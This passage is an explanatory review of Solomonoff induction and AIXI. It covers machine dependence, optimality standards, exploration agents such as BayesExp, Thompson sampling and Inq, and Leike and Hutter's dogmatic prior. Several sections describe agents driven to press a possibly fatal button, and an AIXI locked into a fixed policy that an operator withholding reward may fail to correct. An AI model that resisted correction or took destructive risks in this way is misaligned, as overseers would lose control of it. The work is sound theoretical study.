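If the theory had an independent reason to favour short programs, that reason might also pick out the right language. The usual starting point is Hutter's two maxims, Epicurus's advice to keep every consistent theory and Ockham's razor. Epicurus's advice is already enough for Solomonoff's theorem, so the razor only affects how the weight is divided among the theories, without fixing the formula. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, remarks that any decreasing function of $K$ could serve, with $2^{-K}$ as one example. With $2^{-2K}$, the predictor would incur 200 bits of log loss on a 100-bit source and still converge.

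The total weight is finite and a language has only finitely many programs of each length, so very long programs must have little weight on average. But this is equally true on V, where "ten 0s, then 1s" is one of the short programs. The argument supports a preference for short programs in every language and gives no reason to prefer one language to another.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* makes the bolder claim that Solomonoff's prior solves the old problem of how to choose starting probabilities. This claim is directed at subjective Bayesians, who hold that rationality requires consistent probabilities and proper updating but lets each person choose their own starting probabilities. Sunehag and Hutter offer the most systematic argument for such a claim, deriving the prior from four demands on an agent's behaviour without assuming that the agent has probabilities.

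- **Computability.** When the agent predicts a sequence, it must name a program for a given reference machine that produces the predicted bits. The possible answers are therefore programs.
- **Rationality.** The agent accepts or rejects bets on which program is the true one. If it accepts two bets, it must accept their sum and any positive multiple of either. It must accept a bet that cannot lose, and it may not refuse one that is certain to win. Sunehag and Hutter prove that an agent with these habits behaves as if it had given each program a weight and judged bets by their weighted average reward.
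- **Indifference.** Before any data arrive, the agent's choice may depend only on the lengths of the programs and the rewards at stake.
- **Time consistency.** An observation that agrees with the agent's chosen prediction must not make it switch. This forces the agent to eliminate the programs that failed and keep the relative weights of the rest, as Bayes' rule does.

Indifference produces the simplicity weighting. The closed box from earlier contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. If their codes are 0, 10 and 11, an agent that is indifferent about each successive bit gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The same calculation gives exactly Solomonoff's prior if a universal machine replaces the code table and each program serves as a code for its output. Replacing programs that print sequences with programs that respond to actions leads to AIXI.

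Sunehag and Hutter argue that all four demands are necessary. Without the rationality demand, an agent might always choose the same very short program, and without time consistency, it might later change its mind about its starting beliefs. The proof also assumes that the rewards at stake shrink towards zero along the list of programs. For AIXI, this means lower stakes in environments further down the list. Sunehag and Hutter call this somewhat restrictive and point to a companion paper that uses a different assumption.

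The derivation does not choose between U and V, however, because it applies indifference to the bits of a program for "the reference machine", which somebody has already chosen. With a code that has one symbol for each object in the box, indifference would again give each object a probability of one third. Sunehag and Hutter therefore allow only universal machines, because the weights from a universal machine are never less than a fixed fraction of those from any other computable code. The fraction is 2 to the power of minus the translator's length, so for U and V it is $2^{-1000}$.

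Sterkenburg presents a theorem that further weakens the connection between the prior and short programs. Wood and colleagues proved that feeding fair coin flips to universal machines yields the same priors as mixing sources, and the theorem extends this equivalence to other random inputs, such as flips of a biased coin. If the coin shows 1 nine times in ten, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35, while a program of a single 0 has a probability of 0.1. The longer program has more weight, yet the universal machines together still generate the same set of priors. Each of these priors can be described in terms of fair flips and short programs, but also in other ways in which length does not determine weight.

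### A guarantee that assumes what it needs

One can also defend the prior without claiming that simple theories are likelier to be true. On this view, the weights divide a fixed total among the sources, and the predictor incurs less log loss in learning a source with a larger share. Giving one source a weight of $2^{-100}$ and another $2^{-1100}$ is a decision to learn the first more quickly. Sterkenburg comes close to this position when he traces the predictor's reliability to dominance alone and says that it is unclear what Ockham's razor adds. The defence is sound, but it gives no reason to choose between U and V, because both have the dominance guarantee. Choosing between them requires deciding which sources are worth learning quickly, and that depends on what the world is probably like.

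Many writers on the theory have wanted the guarantee to prove also that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs their argument in two steps: Solomonoff's predictors prefer simple continuations of the data, and Solomonoff proved that these predictors are reliable.

Sterkenburg objects that the argument is circular. The two descriptions of the prior are equivalent, so a predictor that prefers short programs is a Bayesian mixture over all effective (lower semicomputable) sources. A Bayesian mixture learns any source it includes, so the argument reduces to the claim that a predictor that assumes an effective source is reliable if the source is effective. Laplace's rule has a guarantee of the same form. It learns the bias of a coin if a coin produces the data, but this doesn't prove that all data come from coins.

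This objection undermines the claim that Solomonoff's theorem justifies Ockham's razor, but not the theorem itself. A defender can reply that all induction assumes something, and that assuming the data are computable is far weaker than assuming they come from a coin of fixed bias. That seems right, and Sterkenburg himself regards the assumption of effectiveness as the philosophically interesting part of the theory. In 2026 he adds that it is hard to evaluate the claim that nature produces only computable sequences.

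Hans Reichenbach tried to defend induction without assumptions about nature by arguing that it succeeds whenever any method can. The mixture comes close to this standard, because on every sequence its log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant. If people can only use computable methods, the mixture is nearly as good as anything they could use. Sterkenburg objects that the mixture is not itself computable, so people could not use it either.

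### Neth's dilemma

Critics therefore object that the universal prior is arbitrary, because it depends on the choice of machine, and that no program can compute it. Defenders answer the first objection by pointing out that predictors on different machines converge. They answer the second by pointing out that a program can approximate the prior. It can search for short descriptions of the data for a fixed time and use the shortest one it finds, and with more time it gets closer to the true complexity. Solomonoff wrote that the uncomputable ideal could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods. Neth argues that the two answers conflict, because approximations on different machines need not converge.

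His argument starts from the fact that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence built to contradict it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this fact in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. Each predictor gives the infinite sequence built to contradict it a probability of zero. The exact mixtures on U and V give every computable sequence a positive probability, but no computable approximation to either mixture can do so.

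One approximation, $p$, can therefore give a positive probability to a sequence that has probability zero under another, $q$. The two then disagree about which events have probability zero, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer applies. Neth cites Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, who showed in 2018 that if $p$ gives a positive probability to an event that has probability zero under $q$, then $p$ also gives a positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence moves the two towards the largest possible disagreement.

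In a variant of Neth's illustration, let $q$ treat every bit as a fair coin flip, and let $p$ give half its weight to the same fair coin and half to the sequence of all 0s. After ten 0s, $p$ assigns a probability above 99.9 percent to another 0, while $q$ still assigns 1/2. After a thousand 0s, $p$ assigns a probability close to 1 to the 0s never ending, while $q$ assigns this zero, and more 0s widen the gap. Neither is a serious approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, but Putnam's proof shows that better approximations also fail to learn some computable sequences.

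The disagreement can arise because two people approximate predictors on different machines, as with U and V. It can also arise on a single machine if they approximate the same predictor in different ways. Someone who found the one natural language would still have to choose how to approximate the predictor.

Neth considers the proposal to accept only approximations that agree on what has probability zero. These approximations would converge, but they would all rule out at least one computable sequence in advance, and the universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. He also considers a defender who says that the uncomputable mixture is her real prior and the approximations are only tools for calculating it. Neth accepts that this would escape the dilemma if it were possible, but he doubts that it is, because a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior.

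The conflict is real, but it may matter less than the word "polarisation" suggests. Neth shows that approximations can fail to converge, but not that they do so on data anyone is likely to meet. A program can compute a mixture over all sources that run within some fixed time limit. Two such mixtures, written for different machines, both learn any source fast enough to be included in both, so their predictions converge on that source. This requires assuming that the source is fast enough as well as computable, as Neth's argument implies.

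Sterkenburg objects that the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor is nearly empty, because for any computable predictor, somebody can design a universal machine and a time limit that make it count as an approximation. He discusses an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues (2025) gave a neural network random parameters and looked at which function it computed. The probability of a function fell with its complexity roughly as $2^{-K}$ would, with a common compression algorithm used in place of $K$. Mingard and colleagues saw a resemblance to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may be significant, but as evidence of one particular bias that happens to suit much real data. He thinks it would be useful to ask next which data it suits and why.

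### The search for a natural machine

These difficulties would all shrink if one machine were objectively more natural than the rest. Müller looked for a mathematical test of naturalness. His machine with the million stored coin flips can simulate the ordinary machine after reading one extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate his. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general those that other machines need many bits to simulate.

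To turn this into probabilities, Müller set up a random walk among all universal machines. After a machine reads one input bit, the way it handles the remaining input defines another machine. For at least one of the two possible bits, this new machine is universal. The walk moves to that machine, or chooses between the two with a fair coin if both are universal. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would measure naturalness. Averaging the machines' priors, weighted by these shares, would then give a single prior not tied to any particular machine.

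Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines, $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$, in which machine $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. It turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all 0, and into $M_{i+1}$ otherwise. The chance of staying on the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third. The product of all these chances is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at $M_1$ has at least about a 29 percent chance of drifting away and never coming back.

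Stable shares do exist for some smaller families of machines. In one of Müller's examples, a particular string of input bits resets every machine in the family to the same universal machine. But somebody has to choose the string and the machine, and Müller shows that no family with stable shares can be the uniquely natural one, because relabelling its outputs by a computable rule that swaps strings one for one produces another family that works equally well.

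His claim that every other attempt will fail is also based on relabelling. A physicist who records the state of a gas as a string can list the positions first or the velocities first, and a program can convert either record into the other. The complexity of the state depends on the format, and nothing about the gas makes one format the right one. A prior that treated all such formats alike would have to give each string the same probability as infinitely many others, but equal positive probabilities for infinitely many strings add up to infinity. The failure of the random walk is a theorem, while the claim that no cleverer method could succeed is an argument from this symmetry. The argument is strong, because anyone who wanted to exclude the odd relabellings as too complicated would need a language in which to measure their complexity.

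Defenders can still say that the constant is often small enough to ignore. The 1,000 bits that separate U from V limit the total extra log loss over a predictor's whole life, so over a million bits of data they add an average of at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction. Müller replies that work in physics and artificial intelligence often deals with short strings, for which the constant can outweigh everything else. Defenders can instead accept that the choice of machine expresses a person's prior beliefs. Neth says that his dilemma poses no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who never expected a prior free of substantive assumptions. In either case, the 1,000-bit limit depends on both predictors seeing the same data whatever they predict, so it is not guaranteed for an agent whose actions affect its data.

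## A first choice that cannot be undone

An agent can go through only one of two doors. In environment L, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the right door to a reward of 0. In environment R, the rewards are swapped. The program for R is one bit longer, so the weights are 2/3 for L and 1/3 for R.

AIXI's expected value is 2/3 for the left door and 1/3 for the right one, so it goes left. If the true environment is R, the first reward is 0 and the posterior of R rises to 1. AIXI has then identified its environment, but every later reward is also 0 whatever it does, so it loses every reward it could have had. A sequence predictor that started with the wrong one of two hypotheses would also make one mistake, but all its later predictions would be right.

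No other policy does well in both environments. Compared with an agent that knows where it is, a policy that goes left with probability $p$ loses $1-p$ in L and $p$ in R. These losses add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Both environments have short programs and belong to AIXI's class, so if rewards count from the first step, no policy can learn to be optimal in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, apply the same construction to any first action. For each one, there is a computable environment where that action leads to "hell", with reward 0 forever, and every other action leads to "heaven", with reward 1 forever.

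In his list of open problems, Hutter argues that failing at a task no policy can solve is not a flaw in AIXI. He thinks the harder problem is to find a definition of optimality that is demanding but that some agent can still satisfy.

### Environments where mistakes wear off

One approach is to leave out the environments that cause the trouble. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter let the class of environments be smaller than AIXI's and asked when the agent that plans with the mixture does as well as AIμ in the long run. He called a policy self-optimising if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class as the lifetime grows. He proved that if a class has any self-optimising policy, the mixture agent is self-optimising too.

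The proof compares the mixture agent with a rival. Let $\Delta_\rho$ be the reward that the rival loses in environment ρ through not knowing it. The mixture agent maximises the weighted average reward, so its own weighted average loss is no larger than the rival's. Its loss in a single environment ν, multiplied by the weight of ν, is at most that average. Writing $V^{\xi}_{\nu}$ for the value that the mixture agent achieves in ν, this gives

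$$V^{*}_{\nu}-V^{\xi}_{\nu}\;\le\;\frac{1}{w_\nu}\sum_{\rho\in\mathcal{M}}w_\rho\,\Delta_\rho$$

If the rival's losses per step shrink to zero everywhere, so does the right-hand side.

In the earlier example with the actions Left and Right, a rival could try Right once and then stick with the better action. It loses 0.6 in total under program A and nothing under program B, which gives the same average loss of 0.4 as before. The inequality then limits AIXI's total loss to 0.6 under A and 1.2 under B, however many steps it takes. Over 1,000 steps, that is at most 0.0012 per step. For the two doors, a rival that tosses a coin loses half the possible reward in each environment. The inequality then limits AIXI's loss in R to 1.5 times the possible reward, which is no limit because AIXI can't lose more than the possible reward anyway.

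Hutter's main example of a qualifying class is the ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, so the observation serves as a state to which the agent can return. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, which means the agent can recover from any mistake.

A simple self-optimising policy for this class acts at random for the first $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ steps, uses the results to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. With a lifetime of a million steps, the random phase takes 10,000 steps, or 1 percent. The errors in the estimates shrink like one over the square root of the number of random steps, so the loss from them is also about 1 percent, apart from constants that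 depend on the environment. Both losses shrink as the lifetime grows. By the theorem, the mixture agent's loss does too, although the agent is not programmed to begin with a random phase.

This version of the theorem compares agents with different lifetimes, each fixed in advance. Hutter also proves a version for a single agent that lives forever and discounts its rewards, but for ergodic processes it requires the agent to look further ahead as it ages. The discount $1/k^2$ meets this requirement, but the more common geometric discount, which multiplies the weight of each further step by a constant such as 0.9, does not. With a constant of 0.9, the next ten steps always carry 65 percent of the total weight on future rewards, so ten steps of exploration put as large a share at risk at age one million as at age one. Under $1/k^2$, the next ten steps carry only about 1 percent at age 1,000.

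The class of all computable environments contains the two doors, so the theorem's condition fails for AIXI itself.

### A standard that every policy meets

Hutter's other 2002 result, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, needs no condition on the class of environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal because any policy that beat it in this way would have a higher weighted average value, and no policy does. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

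Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another environment can reproduce this history and then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes π's action, and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not Pareto dominate π. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments the "buddies" of π.

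With two doors, L is the buddy of every policy that goes left, and R is the buddy of every policy that goes right. An agent that always chose the action with the lowest expected reward would also have buddies, so it would be Pareto optimal, like AIXI.

Hutter had also proved a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality. If another policy gains in some environments, its weighted losses in others must be at least as large as its weighted gains. Going right instead of left gains 1 in R, which has weight 1/3, and loses 1 in L, which has weight 2/3. This property distinguishes between policies, but it amounts to scoring highest under the agent's own prior, and an intelligence measure built on the same weighted average also depends on the choice of universal machine.

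### Starting the comparison from the present

A different kind of standard excuses past mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare the agent at each step with the best policy that could take over from it at that point. If $h_t$ is the history that policy π has produced by step $t$, the gap is

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)$$

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap approaches zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gaps over all steps so far approaches zero in every environment of the class. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up approaches zero.

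Every policy passes both tests in the two-door environments. An agent behind the wrong door gets 0, but any policy that took over from it would also get 0, so the gap is zero from the second step onwards. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent would count as optimal even if it walked into an inescapable hell, and they think this is unavoidable for learning in environments that do not allow recovery.

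Even this forgiving standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, if the discount is computable. The proof uses two actions, up and down. In the first environment, up always gives 1/2 and down always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy may still try down occasionally, but not for long stretches, because each one would again put its value well below the optimum. With a geometric discount of 0.99, playing down 29 times in a row loses a quarter of the agent's remaining value, so from some step $T$ onwards the policy never does this.

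The second environment is identical up to step $T$. After that, up still gives 1/2 and down still gives 0, except that the 29th down in a row, and every down after it, gives 1. Always playing down has a value of about 0.75 in this environment. The policy never plays down long enough to get the higher reward, so its value stays at or below 1/2. Its percepts are the same in both environments, so its history contains no evidence of that reward.

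An agent can meet the weak standard for some discounts. Lattimore and Hutter construct one for geometric discounting that keeps a list of the environments consistent with its history, acts as if the first were true, and explores in bursts that become rarer over time. No program can carry out this or any other weakly optimal policy, because a second program could reward only the actions that the first does not choose, much as one can build a sequence to defeat any computable predictor.

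For the discount $1/(k(k+1))$, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, not even an uncomputable one. At age $t$, half of the agent's remaining discount weight lies beyond step $2t$. A better reward can therefore lie behind a stretch of exploration as long as the agent's whole life so far, and if the agent kept exploring for that long, the share of its life spent exploring would never shrink. The nearly identical discount $1/k^2$ made learning possible in ergodic Markov decision processes because such a process has a fixed number of states to explore, however old the agent is. The class of all computable environments, by contrast, always includes one where the better reward is as far away as the agent can look.

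### What AIXI leaves untried

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. His result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over those environments.

A small change to the example of Left and Right shows how exploration can end too early. Left gives 0.6 under both programs, while Right gives 0 under program A and 1 under program B. Suppose B is now seven bits longer than A, so the odds are 128 to 1 in favour of A, and the agent uses a geometric discount of 0.99. All its future steps together then count as much as 100 undiscounted ones. Trying Right loses 0.6 if A is true and gains 40 if B is true. The expected loss is almost twice the expected gain, so AIXI chooses Left. Choosing Left never changes the odds, so AIXI makes the same choice at every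 later step. If B is true, it gets 0.6 per step forever, although Right would give 1.

An undiscounted agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps would have tried Right immediately, since the threshold for seven extra bits is 192 steps. The discounted agent lives forever, but discounting makes its entire future count for no more than 100 steps, which limits how much it can gain from what it learns.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) gives a form of Orseau's result that applies to the full mixture. In some computable environment, the gap between AIXI and the best policy is exactly 1/2 from some step onwards. This failure cannot be excused as the one with the two doors was, because nothing irreversible has happened and other policies do close the gap. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploring against exploiting in a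 principled way. AIXI does so in one sense, since it explores exactly as much as its weights and discount make worthwhile, but that amount can be too small to correct the weights.

The guarantee that survives from sequence prediction is on-policy convergence. If AIXI follows its policy π in the true environment μ, then with probability 1

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\;\to\;0$$

The first term is the value AIXI expects from its own policy, and the second is the policy's true value. AIXI therefore learns what its own behaviour is worth. In the example, it correctly predicts a reward of 0.6 from Left every time. It learns nothing about actions it does not take, so its estimate for Right stays where the prior set it.

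A sequence predictor eventually sees enough data to outweigh its prior, but AIXI's prior influences its actions and therefore which data it sees, so the effects of a poor prior can last forever. Leike and Hutter show that for almost any fixed behaviour, there is a prior that keeps AIXI to it.

### Three ways to explore more

AIXI explores too little, and the obvious repair is to add exploration. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that does this, BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013. BayesExp normally acts as AIXI would, but at every step it also calculates how much the most informative course of action would be expected to change its posterior weights, measured in bits. When that amount exceeds a threshold, BayesExp stops pursuing reward and follows the informative course for one effective horizon, the stretch of future that contains nearly all the discounted value. The threshold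 falls towards zero over time.

At odds of 128 to 1, trying Right once would settle which program is true, with an expected information gain of about 0.065 bits. BayesExp does not explore Right at first, but tries it once the exploration threshold falls below that value, whether or not the trial is expected to increase reward. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, for any choice of universal machine.

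Optimism is another remedy. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable environment that its history has not ruled out. It would try Right at the first step, since program B gives a reward of 1 for it, and return to Left if the reward was 0. Each disappointment rules out an environment, so with a finite list of deterministic candidates the agent can be disappointed only finitely often. The full class is too large for the simplest form of this rule, because after any history, and for any action, some remaining program gives a reward of 1 forever, so every action always looks perfect. Sunehag and Hutter proposed optimism in 2012 to make AIXI explore more, and Leike and Hutter mention it as one way to do so.

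The third remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random from the posterior, acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. It draws program B about once in 129 periods, and when it does, it tries Right and discovers the higher reward. Leike and colleagues prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the expected gap between this agent and the best policy approaches zero in every computable environment. But Thompson sampling can be slow. Aslanides ran it 50 times in a simulated maze with a single source of reward, and the agent never found the source within the first 50 steps of a run.

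A vanishing gap does not measure the reward lost along the way. The usual measure is regret, which is the total reward of the best policy for the first $m$ steps minus the agent's own total over those steps. An agent behind the wrong door has a regret of $m$. To keep regret small compared with $m$, Leike and colleagues need a condition they call recoverability. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy up to step $t$ and then switches to the best one. In a recoverable environment, its value after the switch comes arbitrarily close, for large $t$, to that of an agent that followed the best policy all along. The two doors violate this condition as badly as possible, since the value is 0 behind one and 1 behind the other. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that Thompson sampling has small regret compared with $m$ if the environment is recoverable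 and the discount meets a further condition.

Recoverability is a severe condition under a geometric discount. If getting back from the worst state takes ten steps, those steps contain 65 percent of the remaining value at a discount of 0.9, even after a million steps. To meet the condition, the way back would have to become shorter over time. If the horizon grows instead, a fixed delay matters less and less.

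Without recoverability, even complete knowledge of the environment does not guarantee small regret. An agent whose discount falls by more than half at each step prefers a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards to a reward of 0.5 at every step. That choice maximizes the discounted value, but its regret grows in proportion to time.

### The strong standard, met by chance

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, found an agent that satisfies the strong standard as well. In 2015, Leike and Hutter had listed that standard as impossible, but the 2011 theorem covers only deterministic policies. An agent that acts partly at random can let its chance of exploring fall toward zero and still explore infinitely often. A chance of $1/t$ at step $t$ is enough, because the sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots$ grows without bound.

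Independent single steps of this kind would not solve the problem of up and down, because the chance of 29 exploratory downs in a row would shrink like $1/t^{29}$. That has a finite sum, so the agent might never complete the stretch. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq (for "inquisitive"), therefore plans whole expeditions. For each length $m$, it works out the $m$-step plan it expects to learn the most from, and takes the next step of that plan with a probability proportional to the expected information. The probability is also at most $1/(m^2(m+1))$, which keeps the total below 1. Inq decides at each step whether to go on, because the value of an agent that committed to long expeditions would repeatedly collapse.

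Inq's chance of exploring depends on how much remains to be learned rather than on its age. As long as 29 downs might reveal something, the chance of trying them does not shrink to zero. Cohen and colleagues give the environments weights that fall slightly faster than $2^{-K}$, so that the total information to be gained is finite. With probability 1, the chance of exploring and the gap between Inq and the best policy then both approach zero in every environment that follows a computable probability distribution. The proof requires a bounded horizon, so it covers geometric discounting but not an agent that looks ever further ahead.

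### An agent that must press the button

All these agents explore because an untried action might be better, but it might also be fatal. Consider an agent that receives a reward of 0.6 at every step and can press a button. Pressing it gives a reward of 1 forever under one possible program and 0 forever under the other, where 0 forever represents the agent's destruction. (AIXI's formalism can also represent death as missing probability.) The odds are two to one that the button is fatal.

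AIXI values pressing the button at 1/3 and leaving it alone at 0.6, so it never presses. BayesExp can gain about 0.92 bits of information by pressing, and does so once its threshold has fallen below that amount. Thompson sampling presses as soon as it draws the favourable program, which has a probability of 1/3 in each period, so the chance that it has not pressed after ten periods is under 2 percent. The information available from pressing stays the same until the button is pressed, so Inq is equally likely to press at every step and eventually does so with probability 1.

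If the button is fatal, all three end with nothing but still pass the test of asymptotic optimality, because no policy could do better from where they now are. AIXI keeps its reward of 0.6. If the button is harmless, AIXI misses a reward of 1 forever and fails the test. Any agent that passes the test when the button is harmless must also press it when it is fatal, because the two environments look identical until the agent presses.

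Cohen, Catt and Hutter turn this into a general argument in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). For any action whose result the agent has not seen, some computable environment is consistent with the whole history so far and gives a high reward for that action. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore keep trying whatever remains possible. If something that can destroy the agent stays within reach in the true environment, the agent will eventually encounter it. Leike and Hutter had already objected that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The later argument shows that any agent meeting this standard of optimality has the same problem.

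AIXI leaves the button alone because the fatal program is one bit shorter, not because it is cautious. On a universal machine that made the harmless program one bit shorter, pressing would be worth 2/3, and AIXI would press at the first step. Hutter considered an "easy way out" of the search for a standard, which was to call AIXI optimal by construction because no policy has a higher expected reward under its prior. On that view AIXI acts correctly in both cases, even though its survival depends on a two-bit difference in the relative lengths of two programs.

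## A prior that makes AIXI obey any fixed rule

Whether AIXI presses the button depends on which of two programs is shorter, and that depends on the universal machine used to define the prior. For any computable policy, even a pointless one such as "always choose Left" or "output 0 forever", Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as its expected future reward stays above a small threshold. They call this the dogmatic prior because the threat of hell (a reward of 0 forever) for deviating makes AIXI follow the policy like a dogma. The prior still gives every environment in AIXI's class a positive weight, which is all that Solomonoff's guarantee for prediction requires.

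### An environment that punishes one deviation forever

Let π be the chosen policy and ξ an ordinary universal mixture. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that produces percepts with exactly the probabilities of ξ while the agent follows π. After the first action that differs from π, every reward is 0. A program can compute π and can approximate ξ from below, so it can also approximate ν from below. The environment ν therefore belongs to AIXI's class, and a new mixture can give it a large weight:

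$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ε is a small positive number. Every environment keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ times its old weight, so ξ′ is a universal mixture too. If ε is 0.1, the two parts have weights of 0.5 and 0.05, which are 10/11 and 1/11 of the total.

A sequence predictor would recover from such a lopsided start. If it gave 10/11 of its weight to a false source and the rest to ξ, it would incur at most $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5, bits more log loss than ξ over its whole life. AIXI does not recover, because ν and ξ give the same probability to every history $h$ in which the agent has followed π. Bayes' rule then gives ν a posterior weight of

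$$\frac{\frac12\,\nu(h)}{\frac12\,\nu(h)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\approx 0.91$$

This weight is 0.91 at the first step and still 0.91 after a million steps. A single non-zero reward after a deviation would reduce it to 0, but AIXI has to deviate to receive one.

Deviating from π earns nothing with probability 10/11, and with probability 1/11 it earns its expected reward under the ordinary mixture, which is at most 1. A deviation is therefore worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.09. Following π is worth its expected reward under the ordinary mixture, because ν and ξ agree about π. If that is more than 0.1, π's next action is the only optimal one.

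In the example with the actions Left and Right, AIXI tries Right if more than three steps remain. Suppose π is "always choose Left". Under the dogmatic prior, the plan to try Right has its old expected reward with probability 1/11 and brings nothing otherwise. Over ten steps, its expected reward falls from 6.93 to 0.63, while always choosing Left still brings 6. A longer lifetime no longer makes exploration more attractive, because the punishment lasts until the end. Over any long lifetime, the expected reward of always choosing Left is about nine times that of trying Right.

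With a smaller ε, AIXI keeps following π even when π's expected value falls lower. The ordinary mixture always expects some reward from π, and there are only finitely many histories of a given length. For any number of steps, one can therefore choose ε below the lowest value π could have along the way, and AIXI will follow π for all of those steps. With a geometric discount of 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99 percent of the total weight, so an AIXI that follows π for those steps has a value within 0.01 of π's own in every environment, even one that no program can compute. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the prior can make it follow π until the end, so every policy is then the behaviour of AIXI under some universal prior.

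### What releases AIXI from the rule

An operator might try to stop AIXI from following π by withholding reward. Once π's expected reward under the ordinary mixture falls below about 0.09, AIXI has little to lose by deviating, and may do better that way. A commenter in the forum discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* imagines an AIXI whose policy is to print "I am stupid" forever, and doubts that punishment would always work. If ε is small enough, an occasional accidental reward, perhaps from a cosmic ray, could keep the expected reward above ε.

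Leike and Hutter apply the prior to a prediction task in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly and 0 otherwise. Let π be a policy that guesses every third bit correctly and the rest incorrectly. Its average reward is 1/3, well above 0.1, so AIXI follows π even though random guessing would earn 1/2 on average.

Suppose the sequence consists only of 1s, and π guesses 1 at every third step and 0 at the others. AIXI can tell from its rewards that every bit so far has been a 1. It still guesses 0 at two of every three steps, because the dogmatic environment gives no reward for a guess that departs from π, even a correct one, or for any guess after that.

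AIXI escapes the rule π if its horizon is a single step. At a step where π guesses 0, following π brings a reward only if the next bit is a 0, which has probability $p$ under the ordinary mixture. Guessing 1 brings a reward with probability $(1-p)/11$, which is larger than $p$ once $p$ falls below 1/12. After enough 1s, AIXI therefore guesses 1, receives a reward of 1, and rules out the dogmatic environment permanently. Leike and Hutter describe this agent as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". The threat concerns later rewards, which the agent ignores.

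The same calculation shows that a short horizon helps less if the sequence is noisy. If 70 percent of the bits are 1s at random and π always guesses 0, following π brings an expected reward of 0.3 per step and deviating brings 0.7/11, or about 0.06. So AIXI keeps guessing the less common bit even with a horizon of one step.

The prior can also make AIXI keep pulling one lever of a slot machine with several levers, or keep repeating one loop of states, provided that the lever or loop gives a positive average reward. An agent that considered only ergodic Markov decision processes could still learn to act optimally in them. But AIXI's class also contains environments with permanent punishment, and under the dogmatic prior one of these determines its behaviour even though AIXI is not in it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the warning to any Bayesian agent whose class includes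 environments that do not allow recovery, if someone can choose the prior weights freely.

Aslanides reproduced the effect in a simulated maze. He gave a Bayesian agent a prior under which the squares next to its starting corner were probably traps that would make it lose 5 points per step forever, while waiting would make it lose 1 point per step. The maze contained no traps, but the agent sat in the corner for the whole run and collected no positive rewards. Aslanides had designed the prior to produce this result, so the run confirms the mechanism but doesn't indicate how often it would arise by itself.

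### A lifetime in which no action matters

Leike and Hutter's other construction, the indifference prior, makes all policies equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Every program on the new machine begins with $m$ extra bits, and the rest of the program runs on the ordinary machine. If the first extra bit is 1, the new machine flips the agent's first action before passing it to the rest of the program. The second extra bit does the same for the second action, and so on.

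All $2^m$ settings of the extra bits have equal weight. Writing $s$ for the extra bits and $a\oplus s$ for the actions after the swaps, the new mixture is

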